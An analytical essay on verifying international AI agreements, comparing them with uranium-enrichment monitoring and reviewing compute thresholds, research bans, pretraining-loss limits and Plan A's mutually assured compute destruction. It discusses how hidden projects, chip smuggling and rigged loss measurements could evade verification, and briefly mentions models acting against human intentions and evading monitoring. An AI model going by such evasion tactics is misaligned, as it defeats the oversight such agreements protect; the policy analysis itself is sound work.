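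A gaseous diffusion plant pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 move slightly faster and get through more readily, so each pass, or stage, enriches the gas slightly. *Enrichment processes*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that reaching weapon grade takes more than 3,500 stages and that the plant has to run for at least a year before its output settles.

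A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each pass separates the isotopes much more than in gaseous diffusion, and even first-generation centrifuges enrich uranium to weapon grade in 30 to 40 stages, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008).

The K-25 diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres and employed over 10,000 people in 1945, according to the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. Kemp writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By his account, a centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need a few dozen technicians, a single diesel generator and perhaps $20 million.

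### The power and space needed for one bomb a year

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the enriched product and the waste. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

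The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon. At 90% enrichment, 27.8 kg of uranium contains that amount. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the plant must process about 6 tonnes of natural uranium. The formula gives about 5,360 SWU, which matches the figure in Boyer's *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2014), a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

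Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU and modern centrifuges about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. SIPRI gives 2,300 to 3,000 for diffusion, so the often-quoted 2,400 is reasonable. The French company Orano says that centrifuges at its Tricastin site use 50 MW, compared with 2,500 MW for diffusion. That fiftyfold saving is partly due to the centrifuge plant's smaller capacity, which is 7.5 million SWU a year, compared with 10.8 million for the diffusion plant. At those capacities, centrifuges use about 58 kWh per SWU and diffusion used about 2,000, so the saving per SWU is closer to 35-fold.

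The table is based on 5,360 SWU of enrichment over one year. Power is converted to floor area using the densities in Physics Today, which are 10,000 watts per square meter for diffusion and 160 for centrifuges. The middle row uses 200 kWh per SWU, which was typical of centrifuges in the early 1980s.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Average power | Floor area from power density |
|---|---|---|---|
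| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 1.5 MW | 150 m² |
| Older centrifuges | 200 kWh | 120 kW | 760 m² |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kWh | 31 kW | 190 m² |

The centrifuge figures are realistic. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) estimates that a plant with 1,000 older centrifuges, about enough for one bomb a year, would use 200 kW and occupy 500 square meters.

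The diffusion figure is unrealistic, because nobody could fit 3,500 stages, each with its own barrier, compressor and cooler, into 150 square meters. Diffusion plants were enormous mainly because they needed so many stages, and governments that had to build all those stages anyway made the plants big enough for many bombs. Centrifuges saved electricity and also made it practical to build a plant for just one bomb a year.

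AI projects never had such a high minimum size, because a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. But chips give off much more heat per square meter than centrifuges. The 10 MW, 2,000-square-meter building in the earlier example uses 5,000 watts per square meter, half the power density of a diffusion plant and about 30 times that of a centrifuge hall. According to Physics Today, a centrifuge hall's power use is comparable to that of an ordinary food-service building, so infrared cameras can't pick it out.

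### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran's centrifuge program had been running in secret for more than 15 years when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, exposed a site at Natanz in August 2002. Analysts published commercial satellite images of the site within months, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. Investigators then used procurement evidence to help trace the program's first blueprints and components, which Iran received in 1987, to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had copied designs while working for the European enrichment company Urenco.

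In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it knew the plant had been discovered. American officials said they had been watching the site for years, though they published little about how they had learned its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* estimates that the plant's reported 3,000 centrifuges would produce about 1,500 SWU a year.

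Human sources led the public to Natanz, and imagery helped confirm what they said. Kemp says in MIT News' *Explained* that the most powerful insights into Iran's program have come from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. Other technical methods also require someone to know roughly where to look. Habib calculates that the radio signal from the motors of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges is detectable only within 0.5 to 3 km. Gas leaks are undetectable beyond a few kilometers, according to *Physics Today*.

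Slow construction gave the intelligence agencies time. Iran tested its first complete cascade, a group of 164 linked centrifuges, in April 2006, nearly four years after Natanz was exposed. Fordow started enriching uranium more than two years after it was exposed. A hidden AI project that already had its chips might need only a few months to train a model.

These two cases also make detection look easier than it is, because the public hears only about the sites that someone has found. In 2008 Physics Today reported that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later, North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had watched for years.

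### How inspectors adapted

Inspectors originally focused on the nuclear material and sites that a country declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had hidden a weapons program, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors can follow up tips about suspicious places and take environmental samples there. By June 2018, according to MIT News, the agency had used this access for at least 60 visits to facilities outside Iran's declared program.

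Inspectors also track uranium itself, because a hidden plant has much less enriching to do if it starts with material from a declared plant. Boyer calculates that making enough 90% enriched uranium for a bomb takes 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, 1,981 from uranium already enriched to 3.5%, and about 520 from uranium enriched to nearly 20%. At 1,500 SWU a year, Fordow would have needed about three and a half years, 16 months or four months, respectively.

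A hidden enrichment plant that can't divert declared material needs its own supply of uranium hexafluoride gas. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) suggests looking for the conversion plants that make the gas, which may be easier to detect than the centrifuges. Escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air to form a distinctive dust. Kemp has proposed placing cheap sensors around a country to detect this dust and using weather data to trace it back to a few buildings.

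The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and put centrifuge manufacturing under surveillance. For 20 years, the IAEA was to monitor the production of rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders in which the isotopes separate, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. These parts have to survive enormous stress, so few workshops make them. If inspectors know how many rotors a country has made, they can check whether all of them are in declared plants. An AI agreement could account for chips in much the same way.

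### What became of the monitoring

The United States left the deal in 2018, and inspectors have been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. Iran therefore had about four years to build a stock of undeclared centrifuges before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If it made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites in that time, it would have over 1,300 unused advanced machines.

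The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that 3,000 of Iran's IR-2m centrifuges could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in 3.2 months. At the same rate, 1,300 would take a little over seven months, which would be enough for a small secret plant. The IR-2m also needs about a fifth as much space as Iran's first model for the same output.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at known locations, but Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also never visited another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025, just before the attack. The IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear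 watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)).

This is a bad sign for exposure agreements, which need inspections to continue under the threat of attack. Once a state's declared sites have been bombed, it has an obvious reason to keep inspectors away from whatever survives. Iran never agreed to leave its plants open to attack, though, so a state that had signed such a deal might behave differently.

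### How well the comparison fits AI

Centrifuges are more like better chips than better algorithms, because they reduce the electricity needed for each SWU but not the number of SWU needed for a bomb, which is still about 5,000. A better algorithm is more like a way to make the same bomb with a third as many SWU. AI projects benefit from both kinds of improvement at once.

Centrifuges also improved slowly. Glaser's *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (2008) estimates that the output of a single machine rose from 0.44 SWU a year for designs of the 1940s and 1950s to 330 for an American design of the 2000s. The number of machines needed for one bomb a year fell from about 12,000 to 16, although the American machines are around 12 meters tall. That 750-fold gain took half a century or more, or less than 15% a year on average. At the low rate of 3x a year, algorithms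 would improve as much in about six years.

A state that copies a centrifuge design still has to build a working plant. Iran received its first blueprints in 1987 and needed 19 years to run a complete cascade, whereas an AI project can run a copied training program on chips it already has. Copying is also harder to detect than diverting uranium. Inspectors who weigh uranium cylinders can notice when some of the uranium is missing. Boyer says they can weigh a cylinder to within about 1 to 5 kg, and the common sizes hold tonnes. Stealing or copying a model leaves the original in place, so no equivalent measurement would show that a state had copied one to a hidden site.

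But chips are a much better bottleneck than centrifuge parts. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Monitoring centrifuge parts therefore depends heavily on access to a country's workshops, and Iran could withdraw that access. Outsiders can keep counting advanced chips at the few factories that make them even if a state expels inspectors, although this doesn't help with chips the state already has.

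AI projects also have further to shrink. The 290 MW training run in the earlier example draws about 2,400 times as much power as the plant with older centrifuges. Algorithmic progress alone would close that gap in about seven years at 3x a year, or in a little over three years at 10x. Until then, a hidden AI project will probably be easier to find by its power and heat than a centrifuge plant.

Nuclear agreements have partly survived the centrifuge because most countries that could build a bomb chose not to. Kemp, who studied 21 centrifuge programs, says most countries with the technology, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of making weapons. They valued good relations with other countries more than a bomb. Kemp therefore recommends focusing more on why states want weapons and less on controlling the technology. This approach would be harder with AI if governments expect it to give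 them a lasting advantage over everyone else, because they would have much more to gain by cheating than Italy or Sweden did.

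## Limiting research and lowering the compute threshold

Governments could try to prolong an exposure agreement by slowing the efficiency gains, or by tightening the agreement's limits as the gains arrive. Slower gains reduce a in the erosion formula. If better algorithms cut compute needs 1.5x a year instead of 3x, the 10^27 FLOP training run would fit inside a single undetected site after 8.3 years instead of 3.1. The most detailed plan for both slowing the gains and tightening the limits is a draft treaty to stop superintelligence. It relies on restricting research, which is much harder to monitor than a data center.

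### Where draft treaties set the limit

Draft treaties often include a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is banned or monitored. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute, measured in FLOP, is easier to define and measure.

The drafts propose compute thresholds for a ban that differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, while the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets it at 10^27 in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, then in a little over six years a training run at the lower limit would produce a model as good as a run at the higher limit does today.

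The lower limit is much harder to enforce. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100e, while a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 290, far below the detection limit. But the higher limit might not restrain the leading companies at all. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including ones that advanced the frontier. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed all of those models, since each used less than a tenth of that limit.

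### MIRI's agreement

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, but a developer planning a run between the two thresholds must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Governments can't stop people from using them, but they could limit how much anyone improves them.

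The agreement also requires each country to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Eighteen such clusters working together could do it in about 100 days, ignoring the loss from splitting the work. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even in different places.

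MIRI's plan resembles an exposure agreement in that Scher and colleagues want chips gathered at declared sites, partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if somebody broke the deal. But unlike MIRI's plan, an exposure agreement lets the declared projects keep improving their models.

### Lowering the limits as algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Unlike a limit in kilotons, a fixed compute limit such as 10^24 FLOP would allow better models every year as algorithms improve. The table shows how quickly MIRI's limits would have to fall to hold capability constant if algorithms improve 3x a year.

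| Years after signing | Ban above | Monitoring above | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100e |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 0.6 |

By the third year, anyone with a single H100 would have to declare it. If the limits fell 10x a year, that would happen after about 14 months. The limits wouldn't have to fall this fast at first, because Scher and colleagues set them below the level they expect to be dangerous with current algorithms.

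The head of the agreement's technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto. This seems to me a weakness, because a fixed threshold gets looser every year, so a government that wants a looser one only has to block changes. A treaty could instead lower the threshold on a schedule unless both sides agreed to stop. Negotiators would then have to choose a rate, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 3x to 60x a year.

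The monitored runs would help them choose. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP are more capable than those trained with the same compute a year earlier, algorithms have improved despite the ban. But the runs only reveal methods that declared developers are using, and a hidden project might have better ones.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

Lowering the limits stops working once ordinary computers are powerful enough to exceed them. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen eventually if nothing interrupts algorithmic progress. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis of enforcement.

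MIRI's plan therefore bans research that is likely to make general-purpose AI more capable. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. The ban might also cover research that makes cheating easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up by Scher, gives decentralized training as an example. Such a ban would stop researchers from improving DiLoCo, a decentralized training method.

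Scher and colleagues justify the ban by the risk of sudden jumps in efficiency as well as by steady progress. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut compute needs by 7.2x, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Governments can prepare for steady progress, but a jump might come without warning. A 7.2x jump on the day an exposure agreement began would shorten the 3.1 years to 1.3. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning that needs so few chips that limits on compute would hardly matter.

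If an exposure agreement restricted research, the restrictions would have to cover the declared projects too, because a state could copy any better algorithms those projects found to its hidden site. The leading companies would then have to give up much of their current work, and the agreement would start to look like MIRI's.

### Whether a cap on compute also slows algorithms

Researchers use compute to test new algorithms, so a cap on compute might slow their discoveries without any ban on research. To look for evidence of this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from their predecessors. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

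Capping compute at the roughly 10^21 FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Neither cap would have blocked the transformer. Its inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine whose eight older chips were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments behind ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory across many chips, briefly used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have stopped ZeRO, although a cap on total FLOP would not have.

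MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, twice Barnett's hardware cap. More than half of the innovations would therefore have been possible on unmonitored clusters. This is a good argument for MIRI's view that limits on compute aren't enough.

Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and much of the later testing to confirm that ideas hold up in large models. But researchers under a cap would be more careful with their compute. Caps might hold back more innovations in future, because the FLOP needed for innovations that used a significant amount of compute grew about 2.5x a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP and the typical hardware will be around 1,000 H100s.

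An economic model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, points the other way. It assumes that algorithms improve at a rate given by

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra compute helps. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ ÷ β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency, so 3x a year becomes about 1.7x (the square root of 3), and the 3.1 years become 6.1.

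A cap that held E constant would slow progress further. If β is 1, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount every year instead of multiplying. An initial rate equivalent to 3x a year would then give a total gain of only 4.3x after three years, compared with 27x without the cap. It would take about 25 years before the 10^27 FLOP run could fit at a single site. If β is 0.5, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly, it would take eight years.

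These results depend heavily on the assumption that only compute limits research, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families shows that models trained with more compute can complete longer tasks, but this is weak evidence about how people discover algorithms. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 without faster growth in training compute. This is some evidence against the model, although compute for experiments may have grown faster.

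Both Barnett and Whitfill's group could be partly right. A single good idea may take little compute to test, but finding it may require hundreds of failures, and a developer still has to confirm that it works at scale. In that case, a compute cap would slow progress substantially without stopping it. It would slow a hidden project least if the project could copy ideas that others had already tested.

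Governments could also limit how much compute companies spend on research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check it, and spend at most 15% on making models more capable. It estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is plausible. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to this research, so the cap cuts its research compute about fourfold. If the company's total compute kept growing 5x a year, its research compute would return to its original level in eleven months.

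### Checking what researchers do

Barnett's result also makes research hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats eight H100s as effectively undetectable, since no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. People, code and ideas are even harder to detect by satellite. Inspectors have a better chance of catching the later stages of research, because confirming an idea at scale takes more chips.

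The paper lists 28 ways to check on research, many of which apply to companies that have declared themselves. Inspectors could work at these companies full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI could screen all of a company's code for banned work and report only what it flagged, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test the company's models for improvements that its approved methods don't explain.

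Finding an undeclared project is harder. Governments could pay whistleblowers, offer their families asylum, and run sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project. They could also demand short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand one at any site in another member country, and that country cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right, which is discouraging for an AI agreement that would depend on such inspections.

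The paper gives a speculative guess that a legal ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithmic efficiency would improve by 1.12x a year or less, instead of 3x. But AI systems may do most of the research by the time an agreement begins, and they are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

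### Speech, secrecy and states that cheat

A ban on research would also restrict speech, because a better algorithm may be a page of mathematics that anyone can post online. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but point out that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research. The comparison is not very reassuring, because governments controlled nuclear weapons research almost from the start, while universities and companies around the world already work openly on AI. The surveillance powers needed to enforce a ban could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

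Companies and governments would also object to showing their code to a rival's inspectors. AI screening might help, but each side would have to trust that the AI was competent and that the other side hadn't tampered with it. A ban would push the remaining research into secrecy, so rivals could no longer follow it through published papers.

The ban is hardest to enforce when a government breaks it. The threat of prison may deter a company or a professor, but it won't deter scientists whose government has ordered the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. This might encourage a few whistleblowers, but a leader who intended to cheat could make the same declaration.

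A research ban could still slow down a cheating government. In the NanoGPT speedrun, ideas that contestants copied or adapted from elsewhere contributed far more than the ones they invented. If everyone else stopped publishing and improving their methods, a hidden project would have to find its own improvements. But the frontier it had to match would also stop advancing. If the hidden project still improved 1.5x a year while the open projects did not improve, it would fit at one site after 8.3 years, whereas a project that had to match an advancing frontier never would.

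### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a replacement for today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. At the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, models would cross that range in about seven weeks.

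A loss limit's main advantage over a compute threshold is that it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, developers can train a better model every year, whereas a loss limit stops pretraining at the same loss whether reaching it takes 10^26 FLOP or 10^24. A METR commenter quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute because so much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

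Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss, partly because it misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A loss limit could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

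Companies could also cheat on the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even honest companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of text would mostly fix this.

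An exposure agreement is hard to verify because somebody has to run a model to measure its loss. Inspectors can do that at a declared site but not at one they haven't found, and a satellite image that reveals a building's power supply can't show the loss of the models inside.

A loss limit also leaves companies free to keep improving their algorithms. Lorica notes that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues warn that this would build up unused progress that somebody could leak or steal. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, then after two years a hidden project with access to the new methods could cross the limit with a ninth of the compute originally needed. They still think the limit would be worth having because it would buy time, but they would much prefer that companies also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

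## Freezing algorithms while hardware grows

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, assumes that algorithms will leak to hidden projects and aims to make those leaks matter less. Under the plan, the United States and China restrain research on algorithms and let their declared projects improve mainly by adding chips, which nobody can copy. Each side keeps its chips where the other can destroy them. Critics worry that so much hardware would make a collapse of the agreement very dangerous.

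### How the plan works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote its plan as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level then spend years working out how to make more powerful AI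 safe.

The plan relies on a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD). The United States puts almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country catches the other cheating, it can stop the messages and destroy the other's data centers. The sites are in third countries so that an attack need not kill anyone or start a world war, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

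Each country also keeps compute in "cold storage", where the other side can't threaten it, in about the amount it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed and both sides carried out the threat, they would return to roughly the hardware they started with.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM. The main difference is that a MAIM attacker has to find a way into a rival's project, while MACD builds that access in from the start. MACD requires a lot of construction. One reader pointed out that Mongolia's grid has only about 2 gigawatts of capacity, roughly twice what Colossus 2's computing hardware uses. The AI Futures Project replied that new power plants would go up alongside the data centers.

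### Why the plan prefers chips

According to the plan, governments probably couldn't keep algorithms from spreading, because algorithms are information. Instead of secrecy, it proposes Total Research Transparency, under which companies may look for better algorithms but have to publish what they find. The Consortium, the group of countries in the deal, then decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

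Publication is also meant to slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries it must show to competitors. The AI Futures Project calls this "a feature, not a bug". The project still expects some progress, partly because AI safety research will produce better algorithms as a side effect, so the plan would not completely freeze algorithms.

Publishing every method would help hidden projects less than it seems, because the two governments most able to run one would probably know the methods anyway. One critic of the plan wants research kept secret, with American and Chinese officials permanently stationed in each other's labs. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Secrecy would mostly keep the algorithm from everyone else, which would help against terrorists but much less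 against a government that signed the deal intending to cheat.

The plan would also steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software written for particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale.

Regulators may not be able to slow algorithmic progress much. In the same discussion, a commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that supposedly just makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the data also made the model smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. By the time American regulators raise the matter with Indian regulators, European and American companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

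That seems a fair guess, since many improvements are changes to data that look harmless individually. If algorithms improved at half the usual pace of 3x a year, the 10^27 FLOP training run would fit at a single undetected site after about six years, but the plan needs ten. So the plan has to keep declared projects far ahead of hidden ones, because it can't count on keeping the hidden ones weak.

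### How large a hidden project could be

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could hide without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments acted competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents when the plan came out, not counting the chance that somebody finds the project later.

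The hidden project in the story is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development, so the declared projects have about 200 times as much compute for research.

Past smuggling suggests that the upper end of the interval may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. That was about 3.3% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the time, more than twice the top of the plan's interval. The same chips would be only 0.3% of the total by 2029, which is within the interval, but further smuggling at the same rate would exceed it.

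However, smuggling chips was easier than cheating would be for a government under the plan, because the United States was enforcing its export controls without China's help. The smugglers also left a good deal of evidence. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of the missing H100e.

Kokotajlo thinks about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Epoch AI's public list of the largest sites covers only about 27%, so inspectors would have to find most of the rest through company records. Finding chips that a project has already hidden is a separate problem. The story's project is 50 times the size of the smallest ordinary data center that researchers expect to find, but it could be spread across 50 buildings. The AI Futures Project thinks somebody would very likely detect a project that large, though it is less sure of this than of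 its other arguments.

Even so, the hidden project progresses slowly, and Alexander reports that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader worked out that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why it needed so long when the declared projects had nearly reached superintelligence in 2030 and their algorithms were public. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and the hidden project has very little. Another reader added that AI chips may mostly wear out after about five years, which would be a serious problem for a project that can't buy replacements.

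The answer is convincing for a hidden project that has to match the frontier, but not for one that only needs a fixed capability. With 500,000 H100e, the second kind of project could finish the 10^27 FLOP run in 58 days, before its government had benefited from any new algorithm. The best defense of the answer is that the declared AIs would make such a capability less useful, for instance by repairing the flaws in weapons software first. One author argues on similar grounds that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A.

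### What the extra chips would do in a breakdown

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A makes a breakdown much more dangerous. The plan stops an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve faster and faster, from starting, but it keeps adding the chips that would speed one up.

The plan expects the world's compute to grow about 5x a year in the early 2030s and about 1.6x a year later in the decade. This makes it roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

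speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)

With 100 times more compute, the speed-up is 25x, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033. With 10,000 times more, the speed-up is 625x, and the same explosion would take about 14 hours in 2040.

The 14-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally. The plan's range for growth in the later 2030s implies a speed-up of anywhere from 240x to 1,600x. More importantly, nobody knows whether the fivefold rule holds across four orders of magnitude. Experiments and training runs take time however many chips a project has. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the extreme figure, because even an explosion that took two weeks would leave governments very little time to notice it, agree on what it was and respond.

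The hardware growth is also uncertain. Multiplying the 200 million H100e by 10,000 gives 2 trillion. If chips keep getting 1.4 times more efficient every year, running them all in 2040 would take around 18 terawatts, about five times the electricity the world generates now. The plan reaches this scale by having robots build factories and power plants, in an economy that grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If the robots arrive late, both Davidson's problem and the declared projects' lead over a hidden project shrink.

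If the growth happens, inspectors would have to become more accurate every year. According to a commenter, the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of compute has been verified. In 2040, the unverified 0.1% would be 2 billion H100e, ten times the world's total in 2029.

Algorithms banned by the Consortium would build up along with chips, because researchers would keep publishing them. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all of them almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start a dangerously fast explosion as the 2030s went on. Each might fear that another was about to start one, which would give it a reason to go first.

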